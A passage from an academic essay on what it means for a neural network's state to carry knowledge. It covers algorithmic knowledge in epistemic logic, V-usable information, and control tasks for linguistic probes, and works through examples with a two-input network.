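The algorithm can still give wrong answers, and Halpern and colleagues accept that X may then describe a belief. An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when Kφ is true and "No" only when Kφ is false. It is complete if it never answers "?". Xφ implies Kφ if the algorithm is sound, and the two are equivalent if it is also complete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound.

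In the two-input example, a decoder could test whether a + b is greater than 1. When asked whether a equals b, it would answer "Yes" if the test passes and "?" otherwise. This algorithm is sound but incomplete. The agent has algorithmic knowledge that a equals b in the state (+1, +1) but not in (−1, −1), although under K it knows this in both states. Changing the test to |a + b| > 1 and the answer "?" to "No" makes the algorithm sound and complete for this fact.

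The algorithm is part of the local state because, for Halpern and colleagues, having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. In any given situation, either the algorithm that always outputs "Yes" or the one that always outputs "No" gives the right answer. An agent can run both, but this doesn't give it knowledge, because it would also have to know which one to trust. In their blackjack example, two players who see the same cards can know different things because the expert computes more from them.

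An agent with algorithmic knowledge need not know every tautology or every consequence of what it knows. It also need not know algorithmically that it knows something, because its algorithm may not handle questions about its own answers. But if it knows φ algorithmically (Xφ), it knows implicitly that it does (KXφ), because its local state includes both the algorithm and its data.

### A ciphertext under K and under X

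In *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Halpern and Pucella (2012) use the two operators to define secrecy. In a simplified version of their case, Alice encrypts a secret number n and sends it to Betty, and an eavesdropper, Eve, intercepts the ciphertext. Eve's local data is the list of messages she has intercepted, plus any keys she started with. The relevant fact is that n is part of some message on her list.

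If encrypting different messages, or using different keys, never produces the same ciphertext, then n is inside the ciphertext in every run where Eve has the same list. Under K, Eve therefore knows that she has n as soon as she intercepts the ciphertext, so no encryption scheme of this kind could keep a secret. This follows from injectivity, as it does for network states.

Under X, whether Eve knows that she has n depends on her algorithm. The standard one implements an attacker model by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. It starts with the keys Eve already has and repeatedly searches her messages for more, decrypting what it can, until it finds no new keys. It then takes every message apart by splitting joined messages and decrypting those for which it has the key. It returns "Yes" if it finds n and "?" otherwise. If Eve has only the ciphertext, the algorithm returns "?", so she has no algorithmic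 knowledge that she has n, although under K she already knows it. If she later intercepts a message that contains the decryption key, the algorithm returns "Yes".

Halpern and Pucella prove that this algorithm is sound and that it finds exactly the messages an attacker can extract under the Dolev-Yao rules. It returns "?" for any query about what someone knows, including what Eve herself knows. So even when Eve knows algorithmically that she has n, she does not know algorithmically that she knows it. Positive introspection fails here too, this time because of what the algorithm computes rather than a tolerance.

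### Randomised algorithms

An algorithm that tosses coins may answer "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next with the same data, so Xφ has no fixed truth value. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, solve this by making the sequence of coin tosses an extra input. The algorithm is then deterministic for a given sequence, and the probability of Xφ is the total probability of the sequences that lead to "Yes".

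They apply this to an eavesdropper who also guesses r keys at random. If the key space contains N keys and the intercepted messages use k of them, the probability that she reads a message she could not otherwise read is below 1 − e^(−2rk/N). With one 56-bit key and a billion guesses, the probability is less than 3 in 100 million. If she guesses correctly, she gains knowledge in the sense of X, and the algorithm is still sound.

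Many useful algorithms are not quite sound. One of Halpern and Pucella's examples tests whether a coin is double-headed by tossing it once and answering "Yes" if it lands heads. The answer is always "Yes" for a double-headed coin, but it is also "Yes" half the time for a fair coin. They argue that such an answer provides evidence. Its weight is the probability of the answer if the hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of its probabilities under the hypothesis and its negation. Here, a "Yes" has a weight of 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, in favour of a double-headed coin.

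The probability that the coin is double-headed also depends on how common such coins are. If one coin in a hundred is double-headed, a single "Yes" raises the probability only from 1% to about 2%, and ten in a row raise it to about 91%. Probes have the same problem with rare properties. If a probe detects a property in 95% of the states that have it, wrongly reports it in 5% of the others, and only 1% of states have it, then about five in six of its positive answers are wrong. So even when a probe has a high accuracy score, its "yes" on a particular input can be weak grounds for ascribing knowledge.

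### Practical knowledge and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers needed a notion of bounded knowledge before algorithmic knowledge existed. Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, describe an early proposal by Yoram Moses, which adds to Kφ the condition that an efficient algorithm can decide, from the agent's local view, whether Kφ is true. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle developed this into a notion they called practical knowledge. Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, notes that they used bounded knowledge to analyse zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier of a claim without revealing anything else.

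Fischer and Zuck thought that Moses's condition was too strict, because an agent can happen to know the answer to one case of a problem that it cannot solve in general. Square roots modulo a large number n are hard to find if n is the product of two unknown primes. But an agent that picks a number s, squares it, and takes the remainder after dividing by n knows a square root of the result. With n = 77 and s = 10, for example, the result is 23, so the agent knows a square root of 23 modulo 77 without a method for finding roots.

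Their alternative, relative knowledge, uses an efficient algorithm M that outputs either a correct value or "?". An agent knows a value relative to M if M outputs that value when given the agent's view. This is close to Halpern, Moses and Vardi's later definition when the algorithm is sound, but it covers knowledge of values, such as a square root, as well as facts.

A standard zero-knowledge proof shows what the definition is for. The prover wants to convince the verifier that it knows a square root x of y modulo n. In each round:

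1. The prover picks a random z and sends u = z² mod n.
2. The verifier replies with a random bit c.
3. The prover sends w = z if c is 0, or w = zx mod n if c is 1.
4. The verifier checks that w² equals u if c is 0, or uy if c is 1, modulo n.

A prover who could answer both possible values of c in the same round could divide one answer by the other and get a square root of y. A prover who cannot compute a root therefore passes one round with probability at most about 1/2, and t rounds with probability at most about 1/2ᵗ. Fischer and Zuck use this to describe what the verifier knows. After t successful rounds, the verifier believes with confidence 1 − δ that the prover can compute a root with probability at least 1 − ε, where δ = 1/(2ᵗε). With 40 rounds and ε = 0.001, δ is about one in a billion.

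Under K, this would be pointless because y and n determine the roots, so the verifier implicitly knows a root before the proof begins. To express that the verifier doesn't learn a root, cryptographers require that an efficient algorithm, the simulator, could have produced the whole conversation without the prover. In this protocol, the simulator picks c and w first and then computes the u that passes the check. If a dishonest verifier would have chosen a different c after seeing u, the simulator restarts the round. The simulated conversations have the same distribution as real ones, so this proof meets the strictest of Goldreich and Petrank's standards. Other zero-knowledge proofs meet only the computational standard.

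Pucella wrote in 2013 that the relationship between this simulation idea and classical epistemic logic was essentially unexplored, though Halpern, Pass and Raman had published an epistemic formula in 2009 that holds exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge. Roughly, the formula requires that the verifier could already have generated before the conversation whatever it can generate afterward. Ignorance in this sense depends on what an efficient algorithm can produce, not on which possibilities the verifier's information leaves open.

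### Objections to bounded knowledge

Pucella judged that logics of resource-bounded knowledge were still "too immature" to support reasoning about real cryptography. Its security definitions assume attackers who run efficient randomised algorithms, and they depend on some tasks being hard rather than impossible. Possible-worlds models work well for showing whether a task is possible, but not for showing how hard it is.

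The formal foundations have improved since then. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) assigns resource requirements to pieces of evidence and defines operators for what an agent can observe within a given budget of time, memory or energy. It gives axioms for these logics and proves them sound and complete. But its budgets cover the resources needed to obtain evidence, while Pucella's difficulty is mainly with the resources needed to draw conclusions from it, which are what matter to a researcher who already has a network's states.

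The more serious objection is that the choice of algorithm is arbitrary. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella show that for any finite set of formulas, some algorithm makes an agent know exactly those formulas. Without restrictions on the algorithm, X has no interesting logical properties of its own. Requiring soundness does not remove this problem. If all states in a finite run space are distinct, a lookup table can give the right answer for every fact that the input determines. This table is sound and complete, so an agent using it would know as much under X as under K.

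The boundary between algorithm and data is partly a matter of choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that a cryptographic key can count as data or as part of the decryption procedure. A probe's trained weights are similarly hard to classify, since they may contain facts that the probe learned from its labels and not from the state.

Halpern and Pucella have a good reply in the case of security. The algorithm models a particular attacker, so we can use evidence about what attackers can do to correct our choice of algorithm. In their example, an agent in a badly designed protocol sends its own secret key one bit at a time. The Dolev-Yao algorithm does not recognise the bits as a key, so it understates what a real eavesdropper would know. Giving the eavesdropper an algorithm that checks for this fixes the problem without changing the logic.

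This reply works because the attacker has the algorithm. A researcher's probe is not part of the network's local state, so by Halpern, Moses and Vardi's definition, its answers establish what the researcher knows from the state, but not yet what the network knows. The researcher can avoid making claims about their own knowledge depend on a single algorithm by stating the limits a decoder must respect and considering every decoder within them. A family V does this. The researcher must still choose the family, but that choice is explicit.

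## V-usable information: definition, properties and estimation

A family V of decoders may predict a fact better than a guess would, even if it cannot sort every state by that fact. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined a measure of this improvement in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. They adapted the definition of mutual information by allowing only the predictors in V.

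### Predictive families and V-entropy

Let X be what the observer sees, such as a state, and let Y be the fact to predict. A predictor f turns each value x into a probability distribution f[x] over the possible answers, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the answer y. It also accepts an empty input ∅, so f[∅] is its forecast when it sees nothing. The definition has three lines:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

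H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

E is an average over the true distribution of X and Y, and "inf" is the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The first line, the V-entropy, is the lowest average loss without the input. The second line is the lowest average loss with the input, which a different predictor may achieve. The first minus the second is the V-usable information, in bits.

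V must also satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some predictor in V can output a distribution P, then V must contain a predictor that outputs P on every input, including the empty one. The observer can then always ignore X. A linear probe with constant terms meets this condition, because those terms can produce any distribution the probe can output even when all its weights are zero. Without constant terms, the probe fails the condition, because zero weights give every answer the same probability.

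To see why optional ignorance is needed, suppose that Y is "yes" nine times in ten and is independent of X. If the predictors may forecast 90% after seeing X but only 50% on the empty input, H_V(Y) is 1 bit and H_V(Y | X) is 0.47, so X appears to supply 0.53 bits. If the two forecasts are swapped, X appears to supply −0.53 bits. Optional ignorance rules out both results. The best forecast without X is still available with X, so I_V is never negative. I_V is also zero whenever X and Y are independent.

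### Special cases and limits

If V contains every possible predictor, the best one outputs the true conditional probabilities, and I_V is the mutual information.

Another choice of V gives a familiar statistic. Let Y be a number, and let each predictor output a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/2 whose mean is a linear function of x, or a constant if the input is empty. With natural logarithms, the loss is then (y − mean)² plus a constant that cancels in the difference, which leaves

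I_V(X → Y) = Var(Y) − min E[(Y − mean)²] = R² · Var(Y)

where R² is the share of the variance that linear regression explains. Anyone who reports the R² of a linear decoder, as Spiridonov and colleagues in effect did for image patches, is therefore reporting usable information on a different scale.

Linear probes with constant terms can match the overall frequency of each answer, so for them H_V(Y) equals the ordinary entropy H(Y). For any family with this property, I_V lies between zero and the mutual information, and adding predictors never lowers it. For other families, I_V can exceed the mutual information. Suppose that Y is a fair coin, X reveals the result, and every predictor has to give one side 90% and the other 10%. The best loss is 1.74 bits without X and 0.15 bits with it, a difference of 1.58 bits, although Y has only 1 bit of entropy. The excess arises because no predictor in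 the family can give each side 50% when X is unavailable.

### The example with two inputs, in bits

In the example with two inputs, a and b are each +1 or −1, the state is (a, b), and Y is whether they are equal. The mutual information is 1 bit. Let V be the linear probes, which give "equal" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = w₁a + w₂b + c

The probe's loss is log₂(1 + e^(−z)) on equal states and log₂(1 + e^z) on unequal ones. Both functions are convex, so the average loss over two states is at least the loss at their average score. The two equal states have an average score of c, and so do the two unequal ones. Therefore

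average loss ≥ ½ log₂(1 + e^(−c)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^c) ≥ 1

A probe with all its weights at zero has a loss of 1 bit, so no linear probe does better than one that ignores the state. H_V(Y) is also 1 bit, so the linear usable information is 0.

A linear threshold on the score z = a + b − 1 classifies three of the four states correctly, but the average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than ignoring the state. Most of that loss comes from (−1, −1), where the score is −3, so the right answer gets a probability of under 5% and the loss is 4.4 bits.

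Now let the network's next layer compute

relu(a + b) + relu(−a − b) − 1 = ab

which is +1 if the inputs match and −1 if they don't. A linear probe that multiplies this number by a weight w has a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−w)). That is 0.45 bits for w = 1 and 0.01 for w = 5, and it approaches zero as w grows. So H_V(Y | ab) is 0, and the linear usable information is 1 bit.

The data processing inequality still holds. The mutual information with Y is 1 bit both before and after the layer, while the state's information about the inputs falls from 2 bits to 1. Only the usable information rises, because the layer performs the one nonlinear step that the probe could not.

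### Computation can make information usable or unusable

Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with encryption. Let X be a message encrypted with the RSA scheme, Y some label that depends on the message's content, and t the decryption algorithm. If V is a class of models for processing ordinary language, then

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

although X and t(X) have the same mutual information with the label.

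Processing an input can increase its V-usable information, and researchers disagree about whether to call this a violation of the data processing inequality. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, call it a violation. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, write that it is not, since processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is only about wording, because the theorem is about mutual information and has no exceptions, while the corresponding inequality for I_V is false. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that Xu and colleagues never explicitly proved that the I_V inequality can fail, but the two-input example proves it for linear probes.

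Computation can also have the opposite effect. A pseudorandom generator stretches k random bits into n bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from truly random ones with more than a negligible advantage ε(k). The output's ordinary entropy is at most k, since the k starting bits determine everything. Finzi and colleagues use a relative of V-entropy that limits the observer's running time, and prove that running the generator raises it by more than

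n − k − nε(k) − c

where c is a constant. To an observer with limited time, nearly all of the n bits are unpredictable, even though a short program produced them.

Unlike mutual information, V-usable information is not symmetric, so I_V(X → Y) and I_V(Y → X) can differ greatly. For example, a one-way function h is easy to compute but hard to invert. If V contains everything computable in polynomial time, X therefore gives far more usable information about h(X) than h(X) gives about X. Multiplication of two large primes is the usual candidate for a one-way function.

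Finzi and colleagues formalize this as a theorem about the order in which variables are predicted. Under the chain rule for ordinary entropy, the uncertainty in X plus the uncertainty left in Y once X is known equals the same sum with X and Y swapped. If one-way permutations exist (one-way functions that shuffle the strings of n bits), the time-bounded version of this rule fails, and the gap between the two sums grows faster than log n. They also trained transformers on a cellular automaton (a row of cells that a simple rule updates repeatedly) whose rule researchers believe is hard to reverse. The transformers reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the row eight steps later, but not when predicting the earlier row from the later one.

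Xu and colleagues list the lack of a chain rule among the limitations of their measure. Without one, a researcher cannot find the total usable information in a network by adding up the amounts in its separate parts.

The dependence of V-usable information on an observer can be an advantage. Xu and colleagues generated videos of two digits moving deterministically. Every pair of frames in these videos has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot reveal the order of the frames. When they used an image-prediction network as V, usable information was higher for frames closer together, and they could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

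### Estimating usable information from data

The definition uses the true distribution of X and Y, but a researcher has only N labelled examples. Let Î_V be the value obtained by finding the lowest losses on those examples. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Here the losses use natural logarithms, and B is an upper limit on the loss for a single example. R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures the richness of V by how closely the losses of some predictor in V can follow random signs, +1 or −1, assigned to the examples. A rich family can follow almost any pattern of signs, so its R_N is large. For many families R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

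The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution, and actual errors are often much smaller. Suppose every predictor gives each answer a probability of at least 1%, so B is 4.6. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.36 bits, which is a lot for a yes-or-no fact. With a million examples, it falls to 0.036 bits.

The theorem requires the loss to stay within the limit B, but a linear probe with unlimited weights can give probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so its loss has no upper limit and the theorem does not apply. Capping the weights fixes this but changes V. If w can be at most 1, the state ab has only 0.55 bits of linear usable information, whereas the same capped probe gets almost the full bit if the layer outputs 10ab instead.

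Mutual information is harder to estimate in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues discuss two common estimators. One can never return more than the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. The other, when it is optimal, has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/N, where I is the true mutual information in nats and N is the number of examples. If I is 10 and N is 10,000, the standard deviation is at least about 1.5 nats.

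The choice of V involves a trade-off. Usable information is easy to estimate for a weak family, but the family may miss the relation. A few hundred examples would show convincingly that linear probes get no information from (a, b). A rich family would capture the relation but may also fit chance patterns in the sample. If a linear probe fits coin-flip labels perfectly, for example, the estimate from those same examples is close to 1 bit, although the true value is 0.

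The usual remedy is to score the decoders on examples they were not trained on. Ethayarajh and colleagues train one model with the input and another with an empty input, and compare their losses on held-out data. Overfitting now tends to lower the estimate instead of raising it, because an overfitted model is confident in wrong answers. They tested four language models from 2020 or earlier, including BERT, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the training data, the estimates for all four were at their lowest, although accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak.

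Held-out estimates can be negative even though the true value cannot, so Zhang and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 bits as zero. Large neural networks introduce another source of error because training is not guaranteed to find the best predictor in the family, as Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. Linear probes largely avoid this problem because their training is convex.

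### Hiding a variable from one family

Xu and colleagues tested whether information that one family of predictors cannot use is also unusable by others. Their test came from research on fairness, where the aim is to turn a person's records into features Z that don't reveal a sensitive attribute U, such as gender. The standard method trains the features against an adversary that tries to predict U from them. Under mild assumptions, this amounts to minimising I_V(Z → U), where V is the set of predictors the adversary can learn.

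Xu and colleagues trained features against each of three predictive families and then attacked the features with all three. The first family predicts the sensitive attribute from a vote of the training examples, weighted according to their distance from the new one. The other two are neural networks with two and three layers. The data covered income (with gender as the sensitive attribute), credit (age) and health (18 combinations of age and gender).

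The features usually revealed the least about the attribute to the family they had been trained against. In one case, features trained against the voting family looked evenly mixed when plotted, but a two-layer network predicted the attribute from them with an AUC of 0.857. AUC is the probability that the attacker scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

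If V can match the label frequencies and gets no usable information from the features, then no smaller family within V that can also match those frequencies gets any either. This guarantee does not extend to stronger families or to families that are simply different from V.

### Pointwise usable information

I_V is an average over a whole distribution, so it does not tell us how much a particular state contributes. Ethayarajh and colleagues defined a version for single examples. Let g be the best predictor in V without the input and g′ the best with it. The pointwise V-information of an example (x, y) is

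PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Pointwise V-information is positive if seeing x raises the probability of the correct answer and negative if seeing x lowers it. Its average over the distribution is I_V.

A simple case is the witness who misreports a coin toss one time in four. A correct report raises the probability of the true result from 1/2 to 3/4, so the PVI is 0.58 bits. A wrong report lowers it to 1/4, so the PVI is −1 bit. On average, the report carries ¾ × 0.58 − ¼ × 1 = 0.19 bits of information.

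Ethayarajh and colleagues used BERT to calculate the PVI of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The lowest value was −4.6 bits, for "Wash you!", whose correct label is "ungrammatical". The model given the sentence assigned this label about 1/24 of the probability assigned by the model given no input. The researchers judged some of the other sentences with very low values to be mislabelled.

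A correct prediction can have a negative PVI. If 90% of sentences are grammatical and the model gives a grammatical sentence a 60% probability of being grammatical, the prediction is correct but the PVI is −0.58 bits.

PVI still depends on the distribution, because g and g′ are the best predictors for all the examples together. In the two-input example, if all four states are equally likely, the best linear probe ignores its input, and the state (+1, +1) has a PVI of 0. If a is always +1, then b alone determines whether the inputs match, and the same state has a PVI of 1 bit under the same family. Exact-state knowledge similarly depends on the run space, but PVI depends on how probable the states are as well as on which are possible.

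For the same reason, the average PVI over part of a dataset is not the usable information of that part. In the test on sentence pairs, the examples in which the second sentence followed from the first had an average PVI of 1.19 bits for BERT. Treated as a separate distribution, these examples have no usable information, because they all have the same label.

### Does the choice of V decide the answer?

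The obvious objection to V-usable information is that a researcher can get almost any result by choosing the right family. The two-input example bears this out:

| Predictors allowed | Usable information in (a, b) | Usable information in ab |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecasts only | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Linear probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear thresholds with any probability on each side | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
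| Probes with one hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All predictors | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The second and third rows are the most troubling because both families could reasonably be called linear. A threshold can separate (+1, +1) from the other three states, assigning "equal" a probability of 1 for (+1, +1) and 1/3 for the others. This reduces the average loss to 0.69 bits. A linear probe can draw the same boundary, but its confidence must increase with distance from that boundary, so it does not reduce the loss.

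Xu and colleagues reply that V-information is explicit about its assumptions, "as a feature instead of a bug". This is somewhat convincing, because estimators of mutual information for high-dimensional data also rely on a restricted set of functions, but researchers report the results as if they did not depend on that set. Mutual information itself is the case where V contains all predictors, which is rarely realistic. Once V is stated, other researchers can repeat the measurement with the same family or check whether the result holds for a different one.

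An assumption about the observer still has to be justified, which is easiest when the observer exists independently of the measurement. Frey and Ethayarajh studied over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how much usable information a listing's text gave a fine-tuned Llama model for predicting whether an AI agent would select it. This was 0.143 bits higher for listings created after ChatGPT's release, over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human participants, they found little or no change in the information usable by people. Shoppers and AI agents both read these listings, so both quantities are worth measuring, and there is no need to decide which is the real amount of information in the text.

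A linear probe on a network's state does not correspond to any such observer. The linear family is a useful standard for comparing layers if it is kept fixed, but the result alone does not establish what the network can use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information relative to the same family, but one makes no classification errors and the other is wrong half the time. V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, which a system may not contain. One response is to use the network's own later layers as the family.

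A score is also easier to interpret alongside others. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the usable information that a state adds to a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a declared set of simpler information can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can support. Both methods still leave the choice of decoder to the researcher.

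Another objection is that V limits the decoder but not the search for it. Finzi and colleagues note that finding the best predictor in V may require unlimited data or training time. They prefer a single limit on total training and prediction time. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) objects that V-information does not depend on how much data the observer has seen. It proposes a measure that does, and proves that under certain conditions this measure approaches V-information as the data grows without limit. In that sense, V-information is what an observer could use after learning everything its family allows. An actual probe learns from a finite set of labels, and some of its success may come from memorising them.

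## Control tasks: separating the state from the decoder's own learning

A probe may tag words correctly because the network's state represents their parts of speech or because the probe learned the tags during its own training. The word "the", for example, is almost always a determiner. If a probe can identify the current word as "the" from the state, it can learn the right tag from its training labels, even if the network does not group determiners together. Testing the probe on new sentences does not detect this, because those sentences mostly contain words the probe saw in training.

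The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the example of a camera. We can train a neural network to recognise objects in the camera's pictures, but nobody would conclude that the camera has learned to recognise them. The post also describes an imaginary language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network that does not distinguish R from S. If the network's states contained only its own categories, no probe could separate R from S. But if the states also reveal which word is present, a probe can memorise which words are R and which are S, and its high score then hides the network's failure to distinguish them.

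### How to build a control task

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task it can only learn by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control version, they draw one random tag for each word type (a distinct word, as opposed to a token, which is one occurrence of it). Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, so if "dog" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it is labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence.

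The control task assigns each word a random tag, drawn in proportion to the tags' frequency in the real data, so both tasks have the same labels in similar proportions. Since each draw is independent, the control tag of "dog" doesn't help predict the control tag of "cat". A probe has to identify each word from its state and memorise its tag.

The best possible accuracy on the control task is known in advance. It is the share of test tokens whose word types occur in the training data, plus correct guesses on the rest. If 96% of the test tokens are familiar words and one guess in ten is right, the maximum accuracy is 96.4%.

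Hewitt and Liang train the same kind of probe on each task and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Memorising in this sense differs from ordinary overfitting because the memorised labels still work on the test data, so a control task is needed to detect it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them failed on the test data. The study presents such failures as what control tasks were designed to detect, although the test scores are enough to show them.

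### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers. By default, their multi-layer probes had 1,000 hidden units per layer. These were the accuracies for part-of-speech tags, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
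| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With the default settings, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the small gain on the real task could easily come from better memorising. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right. Linear classifiers can fit arbitrary labels on many states, and a fairly small number of common words makes up much of any text.

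Dropout, which sets some of the numbers in a probe to zero at random during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple. It made the linear probe more selective but slightly reduced the selectivity of the multi-layer probes. This is not very surprising, because researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and a memorised tag for a familiar word creates no such gap.

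Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Cutting the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400 also helped, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. A probe must learn random tags word by word, without the general patterns that real tags follow.

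They also tested dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that each word attaches to grammatically, such as the noun that an adjective modifies. In the control version, each word type follows one fixed rule, attaching always to itself, always to the first word of the sentence or always to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of states using a single matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. Dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7 but hardly changed that of the multi-layer probes.

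Choosing a probe is harder here than for tags, because the extra layer adds over three points of accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss some of ELMo's information about sentence structure and that a researcher might reasonably prefer the less selective probe.

### When the better layer depends on the measure

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, but selectivity put the layers in the opposite order. They also included an untrained recurrent network that reads ELMo's context-free word vectors:

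| State | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random ones. The whole gain in selectivity therefore comes from words becoming harder to recognise. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1's higher accuracy may come from word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech. The blog post says that the result "merely reopens the question". The reversal does not hold for dependency edges, where the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

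The comparison with the untrained network is more convincing. On the real task, the probe with a hidden layer does about as well on ELMo's second layer as on the untrained network, but no better. It gets 88.2% of the random tags right on layer 2, compared with 95.5% on the untrained network, so it has less access to word identity on layer 2. Something else in that layer's state must be helping it on the real task.

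In the example with two inputs, each of the four input pairs (a, b) plays the role of a word type. A fair coin toss determines each pair's control label, and the probe is trained on all four pairs. The real task is still to decide whether a equals b.

| Probe and state | Real accuracy | Average control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on (a, b) | 75% | 96.9% | −21.9 |
| One hidden layer on (a, b) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
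| Linear probe on ab | 100% | 75% | 25 |

A linear threshold on (a, b) fits 14 of the 16 labellings exactly and gets three of the four labels right on the other two. Two different pairs share each value of the product ab, so a probe on ab must give both the same label, which is right three times in four on average. Computing ab makes the fact linearly readable and also discards the difference between (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and both effects raise selectivity. A rise in selectivity can therefore mean that a fact has become easier to read, that the input's identity has become harder to read, or both.

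*Model Internal Sleuthing* applied control tasks to 25 models, up to Llama 3.1 8B, and again found linear probes more selective than multi-layer ones. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6 (on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1). For a word's base form it was close to zero, although linear accuracy was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of the models tested on English. The study attributes this accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But the base form depends almost entirely on which word is present, and so does the control label. A probe that recognises words will do well on both tasks, so we should expect selectivity near zero from any state that makes words easy to recognise.

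### Objections and replies

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to this design, partly because it penalises memorising, even though people have to memorise words to know a language.

The best reply is that selectivity discounts what the probe memorises, not what the network memorises. If a network had memorised that "dog" is a noun, its state for "dog" could have something in common with its states for other nouns, and a probe trained only on those other nouns could learn to detect it. Researchers can check this by training and testing the probe on different words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, does this and argues that control tasks no longer apply, since memorised labels are useless for new words. That seems right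 about memorising, but a probe could still learn a rule for computing the answer from other information in the state. That is a good reason to use a single linear layer as the probe, as the study does.

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that control labels are less ambiguous than those in natural language. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so a lookup table with no trained weights would solve the task as well as any method could.

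Some of this is unavoidable, because no probe could learn the tags if "love" received a new random one at each occurrence. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples in a task with three classes, and average accuracy over 13 models was 0.332, which is chance. With the real labels, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. As *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, shuffling tests whether performance depends on the link between labels and states, and not just on the balance of labels or the fitting procedure. It does not measure how well a probe memorises, because nothing the probe could memorise from shuffled labels would help on the test data. The lookup table is given the word, whereas a probe has to recognise it from a vector.

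The objection still partly holds, because control labels have no ambiguity, so the control task can be easier than the real one. On the untrained network, the one-hidden-layer probe had a selectivity of −9.0 for dependency edges, meaning it was more accurate on the control task than on the real one. Selectivity is therefore not the share of a probe's accuracy that remains after removing memorisation.

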